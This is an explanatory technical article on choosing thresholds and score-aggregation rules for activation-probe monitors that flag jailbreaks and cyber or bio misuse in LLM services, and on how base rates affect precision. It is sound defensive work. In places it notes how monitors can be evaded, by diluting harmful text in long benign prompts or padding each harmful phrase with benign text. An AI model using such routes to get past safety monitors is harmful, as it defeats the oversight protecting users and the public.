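# Choosing thresholds for activation monitors deployed at scale

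## Activation monitors and what a threshold decides

An activation monitor is a small classifier that runs alongside a large language model to detect things the operator wants to catch, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or an attempt to get round the model's safety training (a jailbreak). Its input is the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text, rather than the text itself. The monitor scores each exchange, which consists of a user's input and the model's response. If the score exceeds a threshold set by the operator, the system acts, for instance by refusing to answer. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also stops more benign exchanges. Small differences in error rates matter on a large service. If a service handles ten million benign exchanges a day, a monitor that wrongly stops one in a thousand will stop ten thousand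 of them.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Beam, a model from the company Reflection AI, the list is 5,120 numbers long. The activations carry a good deal of information about the text and what the model is doing with it, even though nobody chose what each number should mean. Fairly simple tools can recover some of this information.

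A probe is such a tool: a small classifier trained on activations. The simplest kind, the linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

$$z = w \cdot x + b$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ the constant. The result $z$ is the logit. It can be any number, and a larger one means stronger evidence of whatever the probe detects. A fixed function, the sigmoid, then squeezes the logit into a score between 0 and 1:

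$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 0 becomes a score of 0.5, a logit of 2 becomes 0.88, and a logit of −3 becomes 0.05.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the baseline way to train a probe's weights, which is to run labelled examples through the model and fit a logistic regression to the activations of one layer. Training pushes scores for the harmful examples towards 1 and scores for the rest towards 0. Many recent probes are more elaborate, but they still output a score, so someone still has to choose a threshold. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used a linear probe that reads the activations of every layer, and found that it let more attacks through when it read fewer layers. Reflection AI's probe for Beam, described in *Monitoring Activations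 for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), has about 350,000 trainable parameters and keeps a running memory of the conversation.

A monitor's score between 0 and 1 is often not an accurate probability, so a score above 0.5 may not mean that an exchange is more likely harmful than not. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, a post about probes that identify conversations where the answer could have serious consequences, reports that the probes consistently underestimated the stakes compared with labels from the language model GPT-4o. Such a probe can still be useful for filtering, which requires only that harmful exchanges score higher than benign ones. The sigmoid that converts logits to scores preserves their ranking, so a threshold of about 0.88 on the score flags the same exchanges as a threshold of 2 on the logit.

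### Probes and external classifiers

The main alternative to a probe is an external classifier, a separate language model that classifies the text of an exchange. It works with any model, including one whose activations the operator cannot see. But the operator must pay to run a second model on all of the first model's input and output.

Cunningham and colleagues compare a linear probe with a small external classifier by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, a linear probe on all the layers needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, which comes to 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377 thousand FLOPs per token. A language model needs roughly two FLOPs per parameter per token, so a classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe needs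 about 21,000 times fewer FLOPs because the monitored model has already computed the activations while answering.

Other estimates of the saving depend on the probe and classifier compared. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind estimate a saving of more than 10,000 times over classifiers made by prompting Gemini models. The post on high-stakes conversations puts the saving at a million times.

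The probe's arithmetic is only part of its overhead. Alfano and colleagues measured Beam's serving speed when 64 people used it at once and each token had to wait for its probe score before delivery. When the probe shared one of the four processors that ran the model, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth processor just for the probe cut the loss of output to 0.6%, but that processor is an extra expense.

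Probes use little compute, and they give up less accuracy than one might expect. In 2025 Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science blog that linear probes performed about as well as an external classifier 2% of the size of the model it monitored. A later probe, trained by Cunningham and colleagues, did better than that comparison would suggest. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to jailbreak the model, it stopped more attacks than their smallest external classifier and nearly as many as one built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more benign scientific requests, which is a drawback if scientists are among the customers. Probes and external classifiers tend to make different mistakes, which is a reason to combine them. The probe's ranking of the jailbreak attempts agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two external classifiers' rankings agreed with each other.

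A probe is also tied to its model. Alfano and colleagues' probe enforces one fixed policy on one model, and they leave building a probe that users could redirect without retraining to future work. An operator can sometimes change an external classifier's policy by rewriting its prompt.

Anthropic uses the name "constitutional classifier" for any classifier it has trained on synthetic data generated from written rules about allowed and disallowed content, whether it is a probe or an external classifier. The first generation consisted of external classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. The version that Cunningham and colleagues built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a linear probe on all traffic and an external classifier behind it. Readers therefore can't tell from the name alone whether a probe is involved in protecting a model. Kramár and colleagues at Google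 state explicitly that probes against cyber misuse now run in versions of Gemini that the public uses.

### The rule and its errors

The system flags an exchange when its score $p$ exceeds the threshold $τ$ and otherwise lets it pass. We assume for now that each exchange has a single score, although a probe can produce one at every token.

Any rule of this kind makes two sorts of mistake, and the usual vocabulary consists of different ways of counting them. Take an invented test set of 1,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful and 900 benign, and apply three thresholds to the same scores:

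| Threshold τ | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Benign, flagged | Benign, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 180 | 720 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 9 | 891 |

At τ = 0.5 the monitor flags 45 of the 900 benign exchanges, so its false positive rate (FPR) is 5%. It misses 20 of the 100 harmful ones, so its false negative rate (FNR) is 20%. Recall is the share of harmful exchanges it catches, or 1 − FNR, which is 80% here. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful. The monitor flags 125 exchanges and 80 of them are harmful, so its precision is 64%. The flag rate is the share of all exchanges that the monitor flags, which is 125 in 1,000, or 12.5%.

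Raising τ to 0.8 cuts the FPR to 1% and increases precision to 87%, since only 9 of the 69 remaining flags are wrong. However, recall drops to 60%. Lowering τ to 0.2 increases recall to 95%, but the monitor then flags one benign exchange in five, and about two flags in three are false alarms. On the same data, changing the threshold alone cannot both catch more misuse and reduce false alarms, so doing both requires a better probe.

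Precision and flag rate also depend on the share of exchanges that are harmful, while FPR and recall do not. In the table, one exchange in ten is harmful, far more than any ordinary service would expect. If misuse were rarer, the same monitor at the same threshold would have much lower precision. The flag rate has the practical advantage that an operator can measure it directly from live traffic, whereas the other measures require knowing which exchanges were harmful.

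The tradeoff looks similar on real data. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe at two settings on 6,282 recorded sessions in which a model worked through a multi-step task. The stricter setting caught 80.2% of the sessions that contained something harmful and flagged 0.98% of the benign ones. The looser setting caught 94.1% and flagged 5.44%. Loosening the setting cut missed harmful sessions from about one in five to about one in seventeen, but it multiplied false alarms by more than five. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, which the probe's results don't measure.

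The measured rates also depend on the unit counted. The same researchers divided every session into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, and scored each one. At the looser setting, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 10.83% of benign chunks, twice the rate for benign sessions. Most of the difference comes from benign chunks in sessions that turned harmful elsewhere. The probe flagged 21% of those, against 0.8% of chunks in wholly benign sessions. When the researchers examined some of the 21%, many appeared to be harmful after all, so mislabeling may explain part of that rate. The paper's abstract gives the 93.1% for chunks alongside a 5% limit on false positives for benign sessions. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who takes them as recall and FPR for the same unit will think the probe is more selective than it is.

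Researchers compare monitors without committing to a threshold by drawing a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against FPR as τ varies across all its values. The table gives three points on such a curve: 60% recall at 1% FPR, 80% at 5% and 95% at 20%. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Joining the table's points with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.94.

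The example's full AUROC of 0.94 is high, but it is a poor guide to choosing a monitor because most of the area comes from thresholds with an FPR of 20% or more, at which nobody would run a public service. Alfano and colleagues therefore also report a partial AUROC, which counts only the part of the curve below 10% FPR and rescales it so that guessing still scores 0.5. The example's partial AUROC is 0.85. The two measures can also rank monitors differently. On a test of isolated cybersecurity requests, Alfano and colleagues' probe had a higher full AUROC than an external classifier made from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (0.962 against 0.953) but a lower partial AUROC (0.867 against 0.893).

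### What a flag sets off

The mildest response is to log the exchange and let it continue. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library for running probes inside the software that serves language models. The library has a separate observing mode for this, in which a probe only records and does not delay the model's output. In the other mode, a probe runs in the path of the output and can abort it, though in vLLM, a widely used serving engine, at least one more token usually comes out after the one that triggered the abort.

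Escalation, a step between logging an exchange and stopping it, sends the exchange to a slower and more careful judge. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "layer 0" of the company's monitoring of its internal traffic, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people. An operator can also fall back to a less capable model, so that the user still gets some answer, or refuse the request outright. The harshest response is to suspend the account. Only this response has an effect that outlasts the exchange, so a user suspended by mistake can lose the use of the service rather than the single answer lost to a mistaken refusal.

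Because some mistakes do much more harm than others, one monitor may well have a different threshold for each action. With the scores in the table, an operator could log everything above 0.2, escalate above 0.5 and refuse above 0.8. This would log 180 of the 900 benign exchanges but refuse only 9. Suspending an account would require a still higher threshold, or several flags on the same account. In Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system, a flag from the first-stage probe leads only to a second check, so they can let the probe flag much more traffic than they would be willing to refuse. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on a single probe in their experiments. They passed exchanges below the lower threshold, flagged those above the upper one and used a language model to assess the rest.

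The rule also has to cover exchanges without a score, because a probe can crash or time out. Khatri's library lets the operator choose what happens in those cases. Khatri suggests letting the response continue if the probe only checks quality, and aborting if it guards against something worse than a cut-off answer. Aborting in effect treats a missing score as one above the threshold, so every probe failure counts as a flag, and a failure on benign traffic counts as a false alarm.

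## How token scores become one score, and why length matters

A probe usually computes a logit for every token, so an exchange of 3,000 tokens yields 3,000 logits. The threshold applies to a single number, so the operator needs a rule for combining the logits. On long inputs, this rule can matter as much as the threshold. Kramár and colleagues tested two probes that each flagged about 1% of short benign prompts. On benign prompts close to a million tokens long, the probe that averaged its token scores flagged 0.5%, while the one that took maxima flagged 82%.

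### Averages and maxima

Write $z_t$ for the logit at token $t$ and $n$ for the number of tokens. The simplest rule is the mean:

$$z_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} z_t$$

Averaging the token logits gives every token equal weight, so a harmful passage affects the score less as the text around it grows. Suppose an attack consists of 50 tokens with a logit of 6 each, and ordinary tokens have a logit of −4. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the mean is 1, which the sigmoid turns into a score of 0.73. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the mean is −3.995, compared with −4 for a prompt with no attack, and no usable threshold separates the two.

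The maximum avoids this problem:

$$z_{\text{max}} = \max_{t} z_t$$

The 50 attack tokens now give a score of 6 however long the exchange is. But the maximum depends on only one token, so a single benign word with an unusually high logit is enough to flag the exchange.

Other rules smooth the scores first and then take the maximum. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Anthropic's 2025 blog post on probes, used an exponential moving average (EMA) for this. They turned each logit into a score $s_t$ between 0 and 1 and kept a running average in which older tokens fade:

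$$e_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\,e_{t-1}, \qquad \text{score} = \max_t e_t$$

The average starts at zero. With $α$ = 0.5, the newest token has half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. A single token with a score of 1 among zeros raises the average only to 0.5, while four in a row raise it to 0.94.

This probe had the same training as a mean probe and differed only in how its scores were combined at test time. It did worse than an external classifier that needed 0.6% of the monitored model's compute when scored by the mean, but about as well as a classifier 2% of the model's size when scored by the moving average.

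A rolling mean has a fixed window of $m$ tokens instead of a fading memory:

$$z_{\text{roll}} = \max_{t}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} z_{t-k}$$

Averaging over a wide window greatly reduces the effect of isolated spikes. If one benign token has a logit of 20 and the tokens around it are at −4, the plain maximum is 20, but the highest mean over any ten consecutive tokens is −1.6. A harmful passage of ten tokens at 6 still scores 6. However, a wide window also lowers the scores of harmful passages much shorter than the window.

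### Weights that the probe learns

An attention probe learns during training how much each token should count. It has two lists of weights, a query $q$ that sets a token's influence and a value $v$ that measures its evidence of harm:

$$z_{\text{attn}} = \frac{\sum_t e^{\,q\cdot y_t}\,(v\cdot y_t)}{\sum_t e^{\,q\cdot y_t}}$$

Here $y_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$, which Kramár and colleagues first pass through a small neural network. Their probes usually have several heads, each with its own query and value, and add up the heads' results.

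This looks expensive to recompute at every token, but Kramár and colleagues show that it is not. If $A_t$ is one head's result after $t$ tokens, and $β_t$ is the newest token's share of all the weight so far, then

$$A_t = A_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v\cdot y_t - A_{t-1})$$

The system only has to store two numbers per head, however long the exchange becomes.

The exponentials let a few tokens outweigh thousands of others, but an attention probe still computes an average, so enough benign text can outweigh an attack. Suppose $q\cdot y_t$ is higher by 8 for the 50 attack tokens than for ordinary ones, so that each attack token weighs about 3,000 times as much. Together, the attack tokens account for 99% of the weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 13% in a prompt of a million.

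Kramár and colleagues designed MultiMax for long prompts. It replaces the weighted average with a separate maximum for each of $H$ heads:

$$z_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\ \max_t\,(v_h\cdot y_t)$$

Each head's maximum can fall on a different token, so the sum may combine the highest scores from unrelated parts of a prompt. The same researchers also built a rolling-attention probe, which takes the attention-weighted average within each ten-token window, then the maximum over all windows.

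The best rule depends on what the probe detects. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues) found that attention and plain averaging beat the maximum, the rolling mean and the last token alone. The paper suggests that the stakes of a conversation depend on its whole context, which a rule focused on a few tokens discards. Even the attention probe could react to a single word. It classed a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers deleted "emergency".

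*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) also reports that taking the maximum was worse than reading the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC. But the researchers had fitted those probes only to last tokens, so the result mainly shows that a probe trained for one rule may do badly under another.

### More tokens, more chances of a false alarm

Under a maximum, every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose each benign token has a probability $p$ of exceeding the threshold, independently of all the others. The probability that at least one of $n$ tokens does so is

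$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in a million, the false positive rate is about 0.1% for an exchange of 1,000 tokens, 1% for 10,000, 9.5% for 100,000 and 63% for a million. To bring the rate down to 0.1% at a million tokens, the operator would have to raise the threshold until $p$ was one in a billion. That would let more attacks through at every length.

A language model computes each token's activations from the text before it, so neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores and false alarms come in runs. If each run is 100 tokens long, an average of one high-scoring token per million means one run per hundred million tokens. A million-token prompt then has about a 1% chance of containing a false alarm, compared with 63% if tokens were independent.

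The risk of a false positive also differs between users. A long conversation about cooking may have no tokens near the threshold, so its length hardly matters. A lecture on virology may have hundreds, and the monitor may stop it within the first page. An average FPR across the two users overstates the risk for the cook and understates it for the virologist.

Dependence between tokens slows the growth in false alarms but does not reverse it. In the usual kind of language model, later text does not change the activations of earlier tokens, so adding text to the end can raise the maximum but never lower it. How fast the FPR grows depends on how the false alarms cluster. An operator cannot work this out from short prompts, so the only reliable way to find the FPR for long prompts is to measure it on long prompts.

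### Google's test on long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained nearly all their probes on short prompts. They also set every threshold on short prompts, using a rule that weighs the different kinds of error. For the long test prompts, they took ordinary coding requests and added code from GitHub repositories until the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. To make long attacks, they placed a harmful request before the code, after it or just ahead of the last repository.

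| Probe | Short benign, flagged | Long benign, flagged | Long attacks, missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Linear, moving average then maximum | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.76% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% |

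The mean linear probe missed nearly every long attack, as expected, because averaging dilutes high token scores over a long prompt. The attention probe trained on short prompts did little better. In Kramár and colleagues' own figures, it missed 87.88% of the attacks and flagged none of the 812 benign long prompts, although they write that attention probes trigger too often on long prompts.

The moving-average probe caught almost all the attacks but flagged 13.55% of benign long prompts, about 13 times its rate on short ones. As written, the formula from Kramár and colleagues at Google averages logits, which have no upper limit. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues averaged scores that cannot exceed 1, so a single extreme token probably distorts the Google average more. Even so, false alarms increased with length much more slowly than they would have if each part of a prompt had triggered them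 independently. If the short prompts averaged 10,000 tokens, independence would predict false alarms on about 60% of prompts 90 times as long. If the short prompts averaged fewer tokens, the predicted rate would be higher.

The 20-head MultiMax probe flagged 82.14% of benign long prompts. It adds up 20 maxima, each of which tends to rise with prompt length. The other MultiMax probe flagged 7.76%, though the gap may be partly luck. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data, and MultiMax results varied widely between starting points.

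Raising the threshold only partly helped. When Kramár and colleagues reselected the threshold with less weight on missed attacks, the 20-head probe flagged 0.14% of short benign prompts but 23.40% of long ones.

The researchers chose the rolling-attention probe for their further experiments. It flagged 1.23% of benign long prompts (10 of 812) and missed 3.03% of long attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as an external classifier, flagged 0.7% of the benign prompts and missed 6.06% of the attacks. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55.41% of the attacks, so external classifiers can also fail on long prompts.

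An attention probe whose training data included long prompts did slightly better than rolling attention trained on short prompts. But including the long prompts made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for million-token prompts do not fit in the processors' memory and the system has to keep moving them in and out.

Most of these prompts were near the model's length limit, so the percentages do not apply to a conversation of 20,000 tokens, for example. The long prompts also contained far more code than the short ones, so some of the difference may come from content rather than length.

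### Training a probe that can interrupt a response

Google tested probes on prompts, which a probe can read in full before the model answers. A probe on the model's response has to score the text as the model writes it. In Cunningham and colleagues' system for Claude, the probe updates its score at every token, and a single flag blocks the rest of the response. The decision therefore depends on the maximum running score, however that score is calculated, and a false alarm at any token cuts off a good answer.

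The training data are a poor match for this task. Each exchange has a single label, with nothing to show where the harmful part begins. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to deal with this. The first was to average the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens during training:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

When logits are averaged over a sliding window, an isolated spike has little effect, while harmful content that continues for several words still produces a high average. Windows of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer ones let more attacks through. On live traffic, the monitor uses an exponential moving average instead, because it then stores one number between tokens rather than the last 16 logits.

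The second change was to the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. They gave each position a weight $a_t$ that rises steeply with its averaged logit:

$$L = \sum_t a_t\,\ell\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{u} e^{\bar z_u}}$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a benign one, $σ$ is the sigmoid, and $ℓ$ is cross-entropy, the standard penalty for giving a wrong probability. The general formula also has a temperature, which controls how steeply the weights rise and is set to 1 here.

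The argument for the weights uses two exchanges that open with the same harmless paragraph. One goes on to give instructions for a weapon, and the other stays harmless. An ordinary loss trains the probe to score the shared paragraph 1 in the first exchange and 0 in the second, so the probe ends up scoring it 0.5 even though it is harmless in both. Under the weighted loss, a position with a logit of −4 has about 3,000 times less weight than one with a logit of 4. The probe can therefore give the opening a low score with almost no increase in the loss, as long as it gives the harmful part a high one.

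The weights also make false alarms add more to the loss. In a benign exchange with 1,000 positions scoring −4 and one scoring 4, the ordinary average loss is about 0.02, because the false alarm is only one position in a thousand. The weighted loss is about 3.0, which better reflects the false alarm's effect, since it alone would have stopped the response.

Cunningham and colleagues tested both changes on their collection of jailbreak attempts. They first set every probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the real chatbot conversations in WildChat, a public dataset. Each change alone reduced the share of attacks that got through, and the two together reduced it the most, to about 1.4%.

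They also tried a loss based on the highest probability so far, which more closely matches the rule used in deployment. It did worse, perhaps because each training step then uses only one position.

The researchers cut the test exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so the results do not cover prompts as long as Google's. They also counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after the model had written part of a harmful answer. They acknowledge that this may understate the attack success rate.

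### Requiring more than one piece of evidence

The softmax-weighted loss still concentrates on the highest-scoring stretch of an exchange, and scientific vocabulary can produce such a stretch in a benign conversation. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, proposed a remedy in April 2026. They take the same 16-token averages, pick out the $K$ highest and train the probe on their mean:

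$$z_{\text{top-}K} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{top }K} \bar z_t$$

They set $K$ to 8, so a harmful exchange needs high scores in several windows, and even the eight most suspicious windows in a benign exchange must stay low. Eight windows worked better than four or sixteen. With sixteen, the extra windows apparently contained little evidence and diluted the rest.

This requirement is looser than it sounds, because the windows overlap. One extreme token lies inside 16 of them and can raise all eight of the windows that count. The method therefore has a second part, a penalty $V$ on uneven scores:

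$$V = \frac{\sum_t p_t\,(\bar z_t-\mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}, \qquad L = L_{\text{top-}K} + 0.01\,(1-y)\,V$$

Here $L_{\text{top-}K}$ is the cross-entropy loss for the top-$K$ mean, $p_t$ is a weight that grows with the window's logit, and $μ$ is the weighted mean of the logits. The factor $(1-y)$ switches the penalty off for harmful exchanges, where real evidence can appear in separate places, such as a request near the start and a follow-up much later. When He and colleagues applied the penalty to every exchange, the probe became less accurate.

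Both parts are used only in training. On live traffic, the probe uses a moving average of token scores that gives the newest token 10% of the weight. Averages that gave the newest token more weight did worse.

He and colleagues report that the method raised recall at 1% FPR by 35.55% over a strong streaming baseline. They do not say whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. The second seems likely, because the 16.80% gain they report in log-space AUROC is the difference between 65.35% for Cunningham and colleagues' method and 82.15% for the new one. Log-space AUROC covers FPRs from 0.1% to 10% and gives extra weight to the lowest. Ordinary AUROC rose only from 97.40% to 98.21%.

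Most of the gain came from conversations about biology. On a test set of these, some harmful and some permitted, the new probe built on Llama 3.1 8B had a log-space AUROC of 68.29%. The best competing probe reached 53.53%, and He and colleagues' version of Google's rolling-attention probe reached 19.58%. On a test set that mixed jailbreak attempts with ordinary chat, the new probe scored 96.00% and rolling attention 93.41%. A rule that works well on a million tokens of code can evidently do badly on a few thousand tokens of benign biology.

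The new method did not solve the vocabulary problem. He and colleagues wrote 448 harmless prompts around 64 biological keywords, including crossword clues and requests to fix a typo, and every probe they tested was less accurate on them. Most of the probes also flagged players' requests for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. Long expert conversations remained difficult because technical terms can keep the score high for many tokens in a row.

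Simpler rules often did better on general high-stakes conversations, which averaged about 300 tokens. The weapons-related exchanges averaged about 3,000, but Google's long prompts were about 300 times as long as that. He and colleagues also did not test attackers who knew how the probe worked. Such an attacker could surround each harmful phrase with benign text to keep the window averages low.

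## Rare misuse and the share of alarms that are false

A monitor has a recall and an FPR at the chosen threshold, however it combines its token scores. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on both of these and on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful. If misuse is rare enough, almost all of a monitor's flags can be false even if it flags only one benign exchange in 2,000.

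### From the base rate to precision

Call the base rate $π$, the recall $r$ and the FPR $f$. The monitor flags a share $r$ of the harmful exchanges, so correct flags make up $πr$ of all traffic. In the same way, false flags make up $(1-π)f$. Bayes' rule then gives the precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful exchanges and 9,999,900 benign ones. A monitor with 90% recall flags 90 of the harmful exchanges. If its false positive rate is 0.05%, it also flags about 5,000 benign exchanges. Only 90 of the 5,090 flags are correct, so precision is 1.8%.

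Better recall would hardly change this. A monitor that caught all 100 harmful exchanges would have a precision of 2.0%. For half the flags to be correct, false flags would have to fall to 90 a day, which requires

$$f = \frac{\pi r}{1-\pi} \approx 0.000009$$

or about 0.0009%. That is roughly one fifty-fifth of the original FPR.

The same monitor looks very different when misuse is more common:

| Base rate | Harmful per day | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
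|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 5,000 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,995 | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 4,950 | 95% |

A precision of 1.8% does not make the monitor useless. Bayes' rule can also be written in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{r}{f}$$

Here $r/f$ is 1,800, so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 1,800. About one in 57 flagged exchanges is harmful, compared with one in 100,000 exchanges overall. This makes the monitor very good at selecting exchanges for a closer check. Whether it also justifies refusing 5,000 legitimate requests a day depends on how bad it is to miss a harmful request compared with refusing a legitimate one.

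### The same problem in intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this arithmetic to software that searches a network's logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is people's tendency to ignore how common a condition is when they interpret a test result. If a test is 99% accurate and the disease affects one person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

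Axelsson imagined a small network whose computers wrote a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, gave a base rate of 2 in 100,000 records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion needed a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% were real. Recall mattered much less. At the lower false alarm rate, cutting recall from 100% to 70% reduced the share of real alarms only from two-thirds to 58%.

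Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit an intrusion detection system more than missed intrusions do, and that the false alarm rate should be judged against the number of intrusions expected. The same applies to activation monitors. In the first example, an FPR of just 0.05% produces 50 false flags for every harmful exchange on the service.

Axelsson's assumption about who handles the alarms applies less well to a language model service. He assumed a single security officer with other duties, and studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that such a person would lose faith in the alarms if half were false. A language model service can respond to a flag automatically, by refusing the request or running a second classifier, and it will keep doing so however many flags are false. The problem returns if people review the flags. At two minutes each, 5,090 flags would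 take 170 hours a day, enough work for about 21 full-time reviewers, each of whom would find about four harmful exchanges per shift.

### How rare is misuse?

The base rates in the table are illustrative. An operator cannot simply count misuse on its service, because the count would have to include everything the monitor misses.

OpenAI has published estimates for other rare kinds of conversation. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These messages involve distress rather than misuse, but their rates give a sense of scale. A monitor with 90% recall and an FPR of 0.05% would have a precision of about 47% at the first rate and 15% at the second. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially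 as its definitions and methods change.

With this much uncertainty, a single precision figure is not very informative. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends giving precision over a range of plausible base rates. In its example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of benign interactions. The defence's precision is 47.6% if 1 in 100 interactions is an attack, but 8.3% if 1 in 1,000 is.

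The same paper suggests checking only high-value decisions, such as large money transfers, because attacks make up a larger share of them. A language model operator could similarly restrict its harshest actions to topics where misuse is more common. But benign requests on those topics look more like harmful ones, so the monitor's FPR there is probably higher, which cancels some of the benefit.

Precision measured on a benchmark is even less useful, because the researchers decide how many harmful examples to include. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids this by reporting recall with FPR limited to 10%. It tests monitors that read the text of an AI agent's work. One part of the benchmark has 582 harmful recordings and 583 benign ones, and the monitor with the highest recall there caught 95.6% of the harmful ones. If it flagged exactly 10%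 of the benign ones, its precision would be about 91%. At the same recall and FPR, precision would be below 1% if one recording in a thousand were harmful.

The base rate also depends on what counts as harmful. Pramod and colleagues judge harm by the agent's actions, so they count a flag as false if the user asks for something harmful and the agent immediately refuses. They built such cases by cutting harmful recordings just before the first harmful step and adding a refusal. With most of the models tested, monitors flagged 28% to 48% of these cases even when told to judge the agent's actions. An operator who wants to find users with harmful intentions would count the same flags as correct, and so would calculate a higher base rate and higher precision from the same traffic.

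### Flag rate and false positive rate

The flag rate, which an operator can measure directly, is the denominator of the precision formula:

$$F = \pi r + (1-\pi) f$$

False flags cannot outnumber all flags, so the flag rate always limits the FPR:

$$f \le \frac{F}{1-\pi}$$

If less than 1% of traffic is harmful, the FPR can be at most about 1% larger than the flag rate $F$. For example, if $F$ = 0.05%, the FPR cannot exceed about 0.0505%.

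The flag rate is close to the false positive rate (FPR) only when correct flags are much rarer than false ones. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the monitor in the example has an FPR of 0.05% and a flag rate of 0.0509%. At 1 in 1,000, which most people would still call rare, the flag rate is 0.14%, nearly three times the FPR.

The 0.05% in the example matches a published flag rate. Cunningham and colleagues ran their two-stage system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month without acting on its decisions, a practice called shadow deployment. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries, so its FPR was about 0.05% at most, and much lower if many of those queries were harmful. If it caught 90% of harmful queries, the base rate was at most about 1 in 1,800, because otherwise the correct flags alone would have exceeded 0.05%. The base rate could have been as high as 1 in 1,000 only if recall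 was at most 50%.

Operators can't estimate recall from the flag rate. If the example monitor stopped catching any harmful exchanges, its daily flags would fall from 5,090 to 5,000. The daily total would vary by about 70 in either direction by chance alone, so the operator might not notice the drop.

Cunningham and colleagues report each system's flag rate and the results of paying people to attack it. Their earlier pair of classifiers refused 0.073% of live traffic, and attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in it, or 0.019 per thousand attempts. The newer system with a probe refused 0.050%, and attackers found one serious weakness, or 0.005 per thousand attempts. A two-stage system without a probe refused the least traffic, 0.036%, and attackers found five serious weaknesses, or 0.009 per thousand attempts. The weakness rates are rough because the counts are small, but the flag rates would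 not have predicted their order.

### Why a high AUROC can mislead

AUROC is the average recall over every possible FPR from 0 to 100%:

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 r(f)\,df$$

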